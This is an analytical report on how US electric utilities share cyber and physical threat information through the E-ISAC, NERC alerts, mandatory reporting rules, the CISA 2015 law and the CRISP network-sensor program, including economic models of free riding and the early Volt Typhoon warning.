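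VISOR is well suited to defending against a group like Volt Typhoon, because attackers can use the same search engines to find badly protected routers. It helps prevent intrusions, while most of the E-ISAC's work is detecting them. It also covers only what is visible from outside the network. Shodan will not reveal a retired engineer's account that still works, or an intruder who got in last year before the utility replaced the router.

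Some members send the E-ISAC a spreadsheet of all their physical security incidents every week or month, and receive an analysis of the trends and a comparison with other companies. A cut fence looks like vandalism to the utility that owns it, but may look different if 15 other utilities in the region had one the same month. One anonymous participant, quoted in the E-ISAC's guide, credits this analysis with a "significant reduction in incidents" at several critical sites. However, the guide gives no numbers, and the E-ISAC chose the quotation for a document meant to encourage members to share. Thefts can also fall for other reasons, such as a drop in the price of copper.

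### NERC Alerts, where a reply can be compulsory

Utilities can ignore a portal post. They have less freedom with a NERC Alert, a formal notice to the companies on NERC's register, which must follow its standards whether or not they have joined the E-ISAC. Alerts come in three levels:

- **Level 1, an industry advisory,** provides information, and utilities don't have to reply.
- **Level 2, a recommendation to industry,** proposes specific actions, and the utilities it covers must report back to NERC on what they have done.
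- **Level 3, an essential action,** covers steps that NERC considers necessary for the grid's reliability. NERC's board must approve it first, and utilities must again reply.

A utility that gets a Level 2 alert about a software flaw has to tell NERC how far it has got with the fix. The alert isn't a new reliability standard, though, so the utility's engineers can still decide that their equipment needs a different fix. Having to reply still focuses the company's attention on the flaw, because someone has to find out whether it uses the software, and someone more senior will probably want to see the reply before it goes to NERC.

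Recent security alerts have covered remote access to grid equipment from other countries, preparation for possible Russian cyberattacks, the SolarWinds hack, and a flaw in Log4j. In the SolarWinds case, Russian state hackers had secretly altered the company's network management software, so a routine update gave them a way into customers' systems. Log4j is a small piece of free software built into thousands of other products. In cases like these, many utilities would not know offhand whether they were exposed, so a question they must answer is more useful than a warning.

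The best-documented recent example involves data centers rather than hackers. Since 2022, large data centers have repeatedly disconnected from the grid without warning, causing sudden drops in demand that utilities' planning studies had not predicted. NERC published a Level 2 alert in September 2025. The replies showed that demand from such sites could grow very quickly over the following four years and that the industry needed to act immediately. NERC's board then approved a Level 3 alert on April 16, 2026, according to *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), with publication due around May 4. Utilities would answer multiple-choice and open questions about how they had carried out the alert's actions.

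In this case NERC asked the industry a question and used the answers to justify a stronger demand. That took about eight months, while a broadcast call takes hours. But an alert reaches every company in the categories NERC selects and leaves a record of what each one claims to have done, whereas a call reaches only those who join and doesn't require them to report back.

A utility might voluntarily tell the E-ISAC about a problem, and NERC could later issue an alert that requires hundreds of utilities to answer questions about it. Ball said that the general trends the E-ISAC sees can also inform changes to the mandatory standards. According to RTO Insider, NERC has had to reassure FERC that the E-ISAC does not breach companies' confidentiality when it shares information for this purpose. The E-ISAC's separation from enforcement protects the identity of the utility that reported, but that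 utility and its neighbors could still face a new rule.

### What the membership figures measure

The E-ISAC had more than 1,900 member and partner organizations in December 2025, and its members served more than 85 percent of North American electricity meters. Those figures are good for a voluntary program, although less precise than they look.

The 1,900 includes partners as well as utilities, so it doesn't show that just over half of the nearly 3,500 utility organizations counted by FERC have joined. The meter figure gives most weight to the biggest companies. A utility with two million customers counts as much as 200 towns with 10,000 each, so the missing 15 percent could include many small utilities. The meter figure also leaves out companies with no household customers, such as the owner of a single large power plant, even though an attacker trying to cause a blackout might target that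 plant.

NERC funds the E-ISAC from fees it collects from the industry, which customers eventually pay. The fees for NERC as a whole will reach $153 million by 2029, up from $78 million in 2022, according to comments that the American Public Power Association (2026) and two allied groups sent to NERC on its draft budget. The groups asked NERC to say what improvement it expected from each major investment and how it would measure the result. They also suspected that its spending on threat intelligence might duplicate work by federal agencies. The groups represent utilities that pay the fees, so they have an interest in lower ones, but their question is fair when NERC's budget is growing by about 10 percent a year.

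Membership also doesn't show how many members contribute. RH-ISAC, the equivalent center for shops and hotels, does publish a figure for this. Its *Year in Review 2025* counted 333 core members at the end of the year and reported that 96 percent of members were engaged with the center, while 59 percent actively shared intelligence. So more than a third of members seem to have used the center without contributing. Members shared intelligence nearly 20,000 times. If the 59 percent refers to core members, about 196 companies did all the sharing, an average of roughly 100 times each, though a few may account for much of the total.

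The E-ISAC's guide gives no such percentage, even though it is meant to persuade members to share. A sharing rate would help readers interpret the 1,900 figure, since a center with 1,900 readers and only 50 contributors would work much like a newsletter. RTO Insider reported that the successor to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to develop a strategy against major cyberattacks, has warned that utilities' relationships with the E-ISAC are weaker than they could be. That is consistent with a large membership in which many organizations do little.

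### One compulsory report in a year

The one published count of what utilities send in covers compulsory reports. Under the CIP-008 standard, which also requires them to test their response plans, utilities must tell the E-ISAC and the federal cybersecurity agency about certain attacks and attempted attacks on the systems that run the grid. They must report the most serious kind within one hour of deciding that the incident qualifies. A utility that posts about an incident voluntarily on the portal must still make the compulsory report.

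NERC received only one qualifying report under CIP-008 in 2025, fewer than in any other year on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026). A narrow definition of what qualifies probably explains much of the low number. The cooperative's strange login, for example, was on the office network and would probably not count. The rule also covers only what a utility has noticed, so a group that stays undetected in a control network goes unreported. What Ball told Congress in December 2025 about Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers makes it hard to believe that attackers had nearly given up on the grid.

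This is a fairly strong argument for voluntary sharing. If the E-ISAC had relied on compulsory reports under this standard, its analysts would have had one incident to work with all year, and could not have told whether three utilities were seeing the same thing. The early, ambiguous signs they need to produce useful warnings come from reports that utilities choose to send.

Utilities may not act on the warnings they receive. Counts of members, posts and portal visits measure how much information moves, and they could all double without any utility changing a setting. To find out whether utilities act, the E-ISAC could pick a few important warnings each year and ask members whether they searched their records within a week, whether they found a match, and what they did about it. Even a modest response rate would show whether small utilities have the staff and stored records to search. NERC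 already collects answers of this kind after Level 2 and Level 3 alerts. Utilities report their own progress in these answers, so they are weaker evidence than an inspection, but they are much more relevant than a count of portal accounts to whether a warning made anyone safer.

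## Why utilities share information or keep quiet

NERC received one mandatory incident report in 2025, so nearly everything else the E-ISAC learns from utilities comes from voluntary reports. Utilities have some good reasons not to make them.

### What a report costs the sender

Suppose the retired engineer's account, used for the strange 2 a.m. login at the cooperative, could reach a control system under the stricter CIP standards, which require utilities to cut off access for people who leave. Managers will ask why nobody closed the account, and a lawyer will want to read the report before it goes out. The login is also evidence of a violation, which NERC might treat as minor and not penalize, but the lawyer can't promise that on the first morning.

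Sharing a warning mostly benefits other utilities, since the cooperative can close the account and block the address without telling anyone. If every utility reasons this way, they all wait for warnings that nobody sends. Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it.

### Two utilities and a reason to stay silent

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modeled the incentives in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. In their model, two companies each choose how much to spend on security. More spending makes a break-in less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. A company picks the spending *x* that minimizes *P* × *L* + *x*, where *P* is the probability of a break-in and *L* is the loss it would cause.

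Sharing lets one company benefit from another's security spending. In the simplest model, company 1 spends *x₁*, and company 2 spends *x₂* and shares a fraction *θ₂* of what it learns. Company 1 is then as safe as if it had spent *x₁* + *θ₂x₂* without any sharing.

Suppose two utilities, Alder and Birch, would each spend $90,000 on protection if neither shared information, because beyond that point another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected losses. Each can share either half of what it learns or nothing, and each knows the other's choice before it sets its budget. A utility that receives information spends only what it still needs to reach $90,000 worth of protection. The table shows how much each spends.

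| | Birch shares half | Birch stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Alder shares half | Alder $60,000, Birch $60,000 | Alder $90,000, Birch $45,000 |
| Alder stays silent | Alder $45,000, Birch $90,000 | Alder $90,000, Birch $90,000 |

Both utilities are equally safe in all four cases, so only the spending matters. They spend $120,000 in total if both share and $180,000 if neither does. But if Birch shares, Alder is better off keeping quiet, because it spends $45,000 instead of $60,000. If Birch keeps quiet, Alder spends $90,000 whether or not it shares.

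Alder keeps quiet because, when it shares, Birch cuts its own security budget from $90,000 to $60,000. Birch then has less knowledge to share, and the half it passes to Alder is worth $30,000 instead of $45,000. The model assumes that writing reports costs nothing.

A realistic cost of reporting discourages sharing further. If staff time and legal review cost $5,000, Alder saves money by staying silent whether or not Birch shares. Gordon and colleagues concluded that when companies choose for themselves, the only stable outcome is that neither shares. In this example, Birch could keep sharing with a silent Alder if reporting were free, because it would lose nothing, but the $5,000 cost is enough to stop that.

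In their model, sharing makes a company safer under some assumptions about how spending reduces risk, but slightly less safe under others. In the second case, the company cuts its own security spending by more than the shared information makes up for. In one numerical example, the probability of a break-in rises from about 0.185 percent to 0.194 percent. The company is still better off, since it saves more on security than it adds in expected losses. A utility's neighbors may not be, because they would bear part of the cost of a blackout and get none of the savings.

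### What would make sharing worthwhile

Alder would share if the sharing center gave nothing to silent members, because it would then spend $65,000 as a contributor, including the cost of reporting, instead of $90,000 alone. But the E-ISAC has good reason not to exclude anyone. The utilities with the least to contribute are often small ones that badly need the warnings, and an attacker could use those utilities too.

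Paying contributors would also work. If Birch shares, Alder loses $15,000 by sharing too, plus the $5,000 for reporting, so any reward above $20,000 would be enough. Gordon and colleagues proposed a more elaborate scheme in which the center charges each company for the losses that *other* members suffer from break-ins and pays it a fixed subsidy in return. Each company would then care about the whole group's losses as much as its own. But the center would need to know how much each member could lose and how well its security works, and it's hard to imagine utilities agreeing to a bill whenever another member got hacked.

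The CIP standards may already remove some of the disincentive to share, although nobody designed them to. Alder's problem was that Birch would spend less on its own protection after getting help. If auditors made both utilities keep up $90,000 worth of protection of their own, Birch couldn't cut back, and Alder would get the full $45,000 benefit from Birch whether or not Alder shared. The only remaining reason not to share would be the $5,000 cost of reporting, which is much easier to reduce with simple forms, anonymity and a promise not to punish. The standards require particular protections rather than a level of spending, so the effect in practice is surely weaker. Still, the example suggests that mandatory rules and voluntary sharing can support each other.

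Utilities also have more reason to share than the companies in the model. Gordon and colleagues assumed that neither company gains or loses when the other is hacked, but a utility can lose when a neighbor's failure spreads to its own lines, and most utilities don't compete for the same households. Gordon and colleagues noted that a company that profits from a rival's break-in would have another reason to keep quiet, which may matter for AI developers.

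Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by considering how sharing affects sales. In their model, sharing makes customers trust a company's products more, so it can pay for itself. When one company shares more or invests more in security, the other does too. They found that sharing is worth more in competitive industries and to larger companies. These results are less relevant to a utility whose customers can't switch to another supplier.

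Their account of the losses from sharing fits utilities better. They assumed that a company loses more to leaks and bad publicity as it reports more, but less as others report more. A utility looks careless if it files the only report of the year, but not if dozens of others have reported too. They also described how Next Generation Software Services, a software security firm, cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored center for reporting security flaws. In January 2003 it said that CERT had passed the firm's findings to third parties.

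These are theoretical models of two companies, and the simplest version predicts no sharing. In practice some companies do share, including more than half the members of the retail industry's center. One likely reason is that a company that sends a report can learn something useful in return, such as whether other members have seen the same strange address. The security staff of neighboring utilities also deal with each other for years, and colleagues may stop responding to someone who only takes information.

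### The wall inside NERC

The fear of penalties needs a different remedy, so NERC keeps the E-ISAC separate from its enforcement staff, under what Ball called a strict code of conduct. The essential rule is that E-ISAC staff may not pass what a utility tells them to the people who audit and penalize utilities. The rule has to cover conversation as well as documents, because a remark over lunch ("you might look at how they handle old accounts") could guide an auditor as effectively as a copy of the report.

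The code is hard for an outsider to check because NERC polices its own staff. A utility would probably suspect a leak only if an auditor asked a question that seemed too well aimed. But auditors often ask about old accounts, so a utility that had reported one could never be sure whether the question was routine, a worry it could have avoided by not reporting. The separation therefore has to be real, and utilities have to believe that it is.

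There are some obvious reasons to doubt that the E-ISAC keeps utilities' information from NERC's enforcement staff. Ball, the E-ISAC's chief executive, is responsible for keeping that information confidential but is also a senior vice president of NERC, which enforces the standards. The E-ISAC can also legitimately share general findings for use in writing new standards. According to RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing*, those findings go to NERC and its Regional Entities, which also employ the auditors. A utility has to trust that the findings won't reveal anything specific about it.

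Moving the E-ISAC out of NERC would remove this problem but might create a worse one. NERC's industry-wide fees pay for the E-ISAC, so a utility can't avoid its share of the cost by staying out. An independent center would probably have to charge its members, and some small utilities would leave to save the money. Under the present arrangement, the code of conduct is meant to make it safe for utilities to contribute reports.

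The separation also protects only the utility's report, not the facts behind it. An auditor who asks the cooperative for a list of accounts can still find the retired engineer's open account without help from the E-ISAC. A utility that discovers a violation may do best to warn the industry through the E-ISAC and also report the violation to the enforcement staff in the hope of a lower penalty.

A serious objection to the wall is that it keeps useful information from the regulator. If three utilities told the E-ISAC that intruders had got in through a type of remote access that auditors had approved at all three within the past year, that would be very good evidence that the audits were missing something. The E-ISAC could tell the people who write standards that this kind of access is a weak point, but the auditors wouldn't learn that they had passed the three companies. NERC therefore lacks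 much of the information it would need to find out whether utilities with clean audits suffer fewer break-ins.

The wall is probably still worth keeping, because without it the auditors might not get the three reports either. A small outside team, under its own duty of secrecy, might be able to recover some of the lost information by matching E-ISAC reports with audit results. It would publish only totals, such as how many reported intrusions involved a control that an auditor had recently checked. With few reports, even totals might identify a company, so the team would have to combine several years of data.

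### Reports the law requires

Compulsory reporting directly addresses free riding by making it illegal for a utility to keep quiet. The difficulty is deciding which events utilities must report. If the definition is too narrow, the government receives almost no reports, and if it is too wide, utilities spend time filling in forms during an emergency.

CIP-008 errs on the side of covering too few events. It also lets utilities delay reporting, because its deadlines (an hour for the most serious incidents, the end of the next day for attempts) start only when the utility decides that the event qualifies. A manager who isn't sure can keep investigating in good faith, even though a warning would help other utilities most at that stage.

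The Department of Energy has its own form, DOE-417, for reporting major disturbances on the electric system. The reporting criteria are mainly about consequences, so a utility may have to file after a storm, vandalism or a cyberattack that interrupts service. The most urgent events must be reported within an hour. The department publishes summaries of these reports, so outsiders can see when and where disturbances happened, unlike with the E-ISAC's voluntary reports. But an intruder who stays hidden in a network causes no disturbance, so the form is poorly suited to finding a group like Volt Typhoon.

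Congress tried to fill this gap for all critical industries with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Once the federal cybersecurity agency's final rule takes effect, covered companies will have to report serious cyber incidents to the agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, and many companies, along with members of Congress who had worked on the law, said it covered too much. According to Mondaq's *CISA Announces New CIRCIA Town Halls Focused On "Scope And Burden"* (2026), the final rule was four months late when the agency announced a new round of public meetings for March and early April 2026. The agency asked for ideas on exempting companies below a certain size and on which incidents should count. The final rule was then expected in May 2026. A minimum size would exempt many of the small utilities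 that are least likely to notice an intruder, although they would also find the paperwork hardest.

Utilities would still need voluntary reports even under a good reporting rule. A 72-hour deadline is reasonable for a company handling a crisis, but it is a long time for another company with the same router to wait for a warning.

### The law that protects sharing, and its lapses

Utility lawyers worry about legal risks that NERC can't remove. A customer might sue because a shared network record contained personal details, or a journalist might use a public records law to obtain a report the utility gave to a federal agency. Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, so companies that exchange information about suppliers could also face complaints.

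The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals with these worries for companies that share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. (It has the same initials as the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which causes endless confusion.) According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's summary, the Act:

- exempts sharing between private companies from antitrust liability,
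- protects companies from liability for monitoring their own systems and for disclosing personal information related to a threat,
- keeps shared information out of reach of freedom of information laws,
- preserves trade secret protection and legal privilege (the confidentiality of communications with lawyers), and
- limits federal agencies to using the information for cybersecurity purposes.

The Act also overrides conflicting state laws. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes this as critical to companies' confidence. Without this override, a utility that operates in six states would need to check six sets of rules before sending a warning.

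The Act limits how federal agencies can use shared information, but NERC is a private non-profit, so a utility worried about its next audit probably depends more on NERC's code of conduct than on the Act.

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown. A funding law revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026. It lapsed again until February 3, when President Trump signed a retroactive extension to September 30. In September 2026 a stopgap funding law extended it to December 11, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

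The law lapsed for about six weeks in 2025, and Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reported that the effect on sharing seemed to be limited. Sharing may depend more on trust and habit than on legal protection, or companies may have expected Congress to restore the law quickly and seen little risk in carrying on for a few weeks. A two-year lapse would be a stronger test of whether sharing depends on the law, especially if someone sued over a shared report during it.

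Thirty-five industry associations wrote to congressional leaders on November 1, 2026, to ask for a ten-year renewal of the cyber-threat sharing law in the annual defense bill. The signers included the electricity industry's three main trade groups, which represent investor-owned, public and cooperative utilities, according to *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* (Riley, 2026). The associations argued that AI systems now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have less time to warn each other. They have an interest in legal protection for their members, but their complaint about short extensions is fair, because a legal department that has to recheck the law every few months has a good reason to tell analysts to wait before sharing information.

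Renewal of the law has stalled in the Senate. Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House put an extension through 2035 into its version of the defense bill. In July the Senate fell short of the votes to begin debate on its own version, but that was more about the war with Iran and the size of the budget than about the information-sharing law.

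By early December the Act's future depended on a much larger negotiation. On December 3 Senate majority leader John Thune took the first step toward a Senate vote on a bill that would fund the government after December 11 and might also carry the defense bill (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Negotiators had not finished the text, and the Act had about a week left with no agreed renewal. Congress had attached its earlier extensions to funding bills, so another short extension seemed the easiest outcome. A longer renewal may become easier in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul loses his chairmanship.

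### Where industry and government can talk

The 2015 Act covers indicators, such as a hostile address, and defensive measures, such as the setting that blocks it. Executives and officials also need to discuss matters that fit neither category, such as which substations matter most to military bases, or whether utilities could cope with an attack on the telephone network. Federal law generally requires committees that advise the government to meet in public, and few utility executives would describe their worst weaknesses at a public meeting.

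For years the Department of Homeland Security got around this with the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a legal framework that let companies and agencies hold such talks in private. The department ended it in 2025, but some contact continued. Ball testified that December that utilities and agencies were meeting regularly, sometimes in classified settings, at the Energy Threat Analysis Center, a pilot project led by the Department of Energy. He also asked Congress to give the center a basis in law, which is understandable after Homeland Security shut down the older framework.

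The old council's replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived on July 1, 2026. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department announced it as already established and said it built on lessons from the old council. ANCHOR-CI may have councils for single sectors, for several sectors together, for particular industries and for regions. The regional councils could suit the grid well, since a utility in Maine has more in common with a gas pipeline company in Massachusetts than with a utility in Arizona.

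ANCHOR-CI will run for two years unless the secretary of homeland security extends it. Setting up councils, choosing members and persuading lawyers to let them speak freely could easily take up much of that time. The department has also just ended the previous arrangement, so some companies may hold back until they know whether this one will last.

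## CRISP: government analysis of utilities' network traffic

Most of what the E-ISAC learns from utilities depends on somebody noticing a problem and deciding to report it. By contrast, a utility that joins CRISP installs a device on its network that sends data to a government laboratory whether or not anybody at the utility thinks something is wrong. Its managers and lawyers agree to share data when the utility joins, so they don't have to decide again after a break-in, when they may be worried about a rule violation.

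### From the utility's network to the laboratory

If the cooperative with the retired engineer's account had joined CRISP, it would have a sensor, which the program calls an information sharing device, at the border of its office network. *Sharing can help utilities fight cyber threats*, by the utility security consultant Reddi, places the device just outside the corporate firewall, the equipment that decides which connections from the internet may enter. There the device can record everything the office exchanges with the outside world, including connection attempts that the firewall then refuses.

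Exactly what the device records is less clear. The E-ISAC's guide for members describes it only as "network data". The alerts utilities receive contain hostile internet addresses and domain names (the readable names that computers translate into addresses), so the data must at least show which address contacted which. A record of the strange login might show that an outside address connected to the cooperative's remote access gateway at 2:04 a.m., stayed connected for 40 minutes and received 300 megabytes.

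The device encrypts the data and sends it to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which runs the CRISP analysis center. Argonne National Laboratory, another government research center, also receives data, according to *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities* (Behr, 2016). The cooperative still owns its data.

The laboratory's analysts can compare the cooperative's record with those of other participants, much as the E-ISAC compares reports. They can also compare it with classified government intelligence, which no utility could do itself.

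Suppose an American intelligence agency has learned, from a source inside a foreign government, that a hacking group rents a particular server. If the agency sent the server's address to thousands of utilities, the group would probably hear of it, switch servers and start looking for the source. CRISP avoids this by sending the utilities' records to people who are cleared to know the address. The Department of Energy belongs to the US intelligence community, and its *The role of information sharing and analysis in protecting the grid* (2017) describes analysis with both classified and unclassified tools. At the time, the department was also working with the intelligence agencies on a way to run a special set of intelligence tools directly on CRISP data.

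If there is a match, the laboratory has to give the cooperative enough information to act on without revealing how the government knew. A message such as "Check whatever this address reached on March 3" may be enough. But an analyst who gets a warning without an explanation could have trouble persuading her managers to shut down the gateway that half the staff use to work from home.

### How the results come back

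Soon after Congress passed the 2015 information sharing law, Reddi wrote that participants receive machine-readable alerts every five to 15 minutes, depending on the level of activity. A utility can load these directly into the tools that detect or block suspicious connections. The Department of Energy described site-specific briefings for more serious cases. Participants can also talk to CRISP analysts about what a finding means and how to respond.

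Utilities outside the program receive only part of what it finds. The laboratories protect the identity of whoever supplied the data, and the E-ISAC posts indicators and descriptions of the attackers' activity on its portal. A utility with no sensor can therefore learn of a hostile address that CRISP found elsewhere. But the laboratory doesn't check that utility's traffic, so the utility has to search its own records, if it kept any.

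The E-ISAC's staff also search the CRISP data for intruders that no automatic alert has flagged. Ball said these searches have helped find gaps in utilities' defenses, but he gave no number.

CRISP sends alerts but doesn't block anything. Ramirez (2022), an E-ISAC analyst, says in the slides *Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center* that it provides "Cyber Intelligence instead of Cyber Security". If an alert arrives on Friday night and nobody at the cooperative reads it or has connected it to a blocking tool, the intruder can keep operating all weekend.

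The Department of Homeland Security had a program that worked in the opposite direction, giving classified indicators to approved technology firms, which filtered their customers' traffic and blocked what matched. An industry official told Behr that this typically cost about $5,000 a month and that the share of energy companies using it was still in single digits. A service that blocks attacks seems more useful to a small utility with no security staff than one that describes them, but it can only stop what is already on its list. Analysts with records from dozens of utilities have some chance of finding a group that nobody has listed.

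### What a sensor at the border misses

How much the analysts can learn depends on whether the intruder's traffic passes the sensor. The table shows an imaginary intruder's path through the cooperative.

| What the intruder does | Does the traffic pass the sensor? | What analysts could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in from the internet through the remote access gateway | Yes | The outside address and the time |
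| Uses the engineer's account to search an internal file server | No | Nothing |
| Moves from the office network to the computers that control substations | No | Nothing |
| Sends copied files out over an encrypted connection | Yes | That data left and where it went, but not what it was |
| Reads the cooperative's email at the cloud company that hosts it | No | Nothing |

The rows with "nothing" include most of what a group does when it lives off the land, because it can move between the victim's own computers without crossing the network border. The E-ISAC describes CRISP as covering IT networks, so CRISP also leaves out the OT, where an attacker could cut off power.

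Encryption hides the content of network traffic, but analysts can still see, for example, that a utility's network sent two gigabytes to a server in another country on a Sunday. They can't tell whether the data was substation drawings or an employee's personal videos.

Many firewalls also make every computer in an office share one outside address, so a sensor beyond the firewall can show that a computer at the cooperative contacted a hostile server, but not which computer did. The cooperative has to look that up in its own firewall records. A utility that deletes those records after a week may be unable to do much with a warning that arrives ten days after the contact.

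Volt Typhoon makes a utility's network border harder to monitor because it works through hijacked routers in homes and small offices. A login might seem to come from a dentist's office in the next town, and neither the utility nor an analyst without outside information would have reason to suspect that address. But if the government has secretly identified the hijacked routers, the login stands out at once. Classified intelligence is probably most useful in cases like this, as long as the list of routers stays current.

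The accounts that place the sensor at the outer border date from around 2016. The E-ISAC's 2026 guide says only that devices go into "participating environments", so some utilities may now have them deeper inside their networks. Utilities will have to rely mainly on their own monitoring for traffic deep inside control networks, and the newest CIP standard will require such monitoring.

### When CRISP began and what it costs

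Sources give different starting dates for CRISP. Behr wrote in July 2016 that the Department of Energy had launched a forerunner a decade earlier and that CRISP became fully operational in 2015. The department says it handed management of CRISP to industry in 2014, with the E-ISAC in charge. Ball told Congress in December 2025 that nine years had passed since the program's "inception", which would put its start in 2016.

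Most of these dates mark different stages of the program. The government built and tested the technology from about 2006, transferred the program to the E-ISAC in 2014, and had it fully running a year later. Ball's date doesn't fit, because by mid-2016 CRISP already covered utilities serving three-quarters of the population. Nine years from the transfer would be 2023, so the phrase may be left over from earlier testimony. For most purposes, 2014 is the sensible date to use for CRISP as an industry program.

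CRISP's budget in 2016 was $8 million, and the participating utilities paid most of it. NERC and the department wouldn't discuss what an individual utility paid, but industry officials told Behr that CRISP could cost several hundred thousand dollars to install and almost as much again each year. That is consistent with the budget, which would have come to about $308,000 each if 26 utilities had split it equally.

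Participants still pay a fee. The Department of Energy's *Energy Sector Cybersecurity Preparedness* describes CRISP as jointly funded by the department and industry. In 2016 the department was considering a cheaper, simpler version, unofficially called CRISP Light. Duane Highley, an executive at an Arkansas electric cooperative who helped lead the industry's cybersecurity committee, said the industry needed a low-cost option and that he thought one was possible.

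In 2018 the department began a subsidy, CRISP +30, that helped smaller utilities join, mostly cooperatives and city-owned companies. Some of them supply military sites in remote areas, so their networks may interest a foreign government more than their size suggests. Ball put "previous funding" at about $3 million a year and asked Congress for enough to continue or expand the program. If the name refers to 30 additional utilities, that comes to about $100,000 a year each, well below the 2016 price. In that case, either the sensors have become cheaper or the small utilities have had to pay the rest themselves.

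### Most of the customers, few of the utilities

Official statements describe CRISP's reach by the share of electricity customers whose utilities take part. In October 2017, the Department of Energy reported more than 26 utilities and 75 percent of customers. The department's figure was still roughly 75 percent in December 2020. In December 2025, Ball put the share at more than 90 percent of US customers.

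Twenty-six utilities is less than 1 percent of the roughly 3,000 in the country. They can serve three-quarters of the customers because a few utilities are enormous and most are tiny. Take a simplified country with 100 million customers and 3,000 utilities:

- The 26 largest utilities have 75 million customers between them, an average of about 2.9 million each.
- The next 50 have 300,000 each, or 15 million altogether. With them, the program covers 90 percent of customers.
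- The other 2,924 utilities share the last 10 million customers, about 3,400 each.

In this country, a program with 76 members could truthfully claim 90 percent coverage while 97 percent of utilities had no sensor. The real US figures will differ, but the sizes of US utilities are similarly skewed.

This also explains why small utilities find it hard to join. A fee of $300,000 a year comes to about 10 cents per customer for a utility with 2.9 million customers, but $88 per customer for one with 3,400. For the smaller utility, the fee might well exceed all its other security spending.

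Starting with the largest utilities is the right choice if the sensors are meant to protect as many people as possible. Mark Weatherford, a former Homeland Security cybersecurity official, told Behr that people didn't generally see the small utilities as a threat to the national high-voltage grid. But 90 percent coverage is less useful than it sounds for spotting a new attacker early, because a group that wants to practice, or wants a quiet way into the network of a nearby military base, may choose a utility with 3,400 customers and one person who looks after the computers.

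The growth in coverage is also hard to interpret. In July 2018 Energy Secretary Rick Perry said he hoped to double the number of participating utilities that year, according to Nextgov's *DOE looks to double number of electric utilities sharing cyber threat data*. The published share of customers hadn't changed by the end of 2020. Perry may have missed his target, the department may have kept repeating an old number, or the new participants may have been small utilities. In the simplified country, 26 more utilities with 50,000 customers each would add only 1.3 percentage points.

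Ball's figures also seem to contradict each other. He said that E-ISAC members serve more than 85 percent of meters, yet CRISP, a smaller program, covers more than 90 percent of customers. The first figure is for North America and the second for the United States, so both can be correct if fewer Canadian and Mexican utilities belong to E-ISAC. A utility manager could not learn from either figure what fraction of similar companies take part.

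### The Volt Typhoon warning

The best evidence that CRISP can find state attackers is Ball's claim to Congress that it began reporting on Volt Typhoon to the Department of Energy and participating utilities in October 2022. That was about seven months before the public learned of the group in May 2023. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a later advisory from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, confirms the May 2023 date.

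Seven months would give a utility time to replace its old routers, close unused accounts and review its login records before the attackers knew anyone had identified them. A careful group changes its methods after a public notice.

However, Ball heads the organization that manages CRISP, and he made the claim in testimony that asked Congress to fund part of the program. That is no reason to think the claim false, since he gave a congressional committee a specific month, and the officials and utilities who received the reports could contradict him. But the public cannot check his summary against anything else.

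Ball didn't describe what the October reports contained. They could have named a Chinese group, described its methods and listed the hijacked routers, or given only a few addresses with a note that the activity looked suspicious. He said that the early reporting enabled the industry to take "proactive mitigations", which doesn't mean that anyone took them. It would help to know how many participants searched their records before May 2023, how many found traces of the group, and how many removed an intruder. The E-ISAC could publish those numbers without naming any utility.

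It is also unclear who made the discovery. The laboratory's analysts might have noticed an odd pattern across several utilities and alerted the government, which would show that pooled network data can reveal an unknown attacker. Or the government might already have known about the group and used CRISP to see which utilities the group had reached. That would show that CRISP is a good way to deliver secrets to companies, which is also valuable but needs much less data.

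In either case, CRISP's first report came more than a year after Volt Typhoon became active. Ball mentioned reports to the department and to the CRISP community, but did not say what the thousands of utilities without a sensor received before May 2023. Limiting a warning to a small group keeps it secret longer but leaves everyone else exposed in the meantime.

Perry made a similar claim in 2018 about Russian hackers who had broken into the American energy system. He credited close collaboration with private companies for identifying the intrusions, and said they would probably have gone undiscovered otherwise. He talked about doubling CRISP in the same appearance, but Nextgov doesn't report him saying that CRISP found the Russians, so this is much weaker evidence than Ball's statement.

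### What the inspectors checked

The 2015 information sharing law requires the Department of Energy's inspector general to report to Congress at least every two years on how the department shares threat information. These reports come closest to an independent review of CRISP in this group of sources, but they address a different question.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2023) covered 2021 and 2022. It found that the department had done what the law required, and it made no recommendations. The inspectors tested compliance with the law but, as the report states, not how effective the department's efforts were, so the department could have passed even if its program had never caught an attacker.

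According to the report, the department shared just over 1,100 indicators with private companies through CRISP during 2019 and 2020, about 11 a week. In the same two years it sent Homeland Security more than seven million items of data containing indicators and defensive measures.

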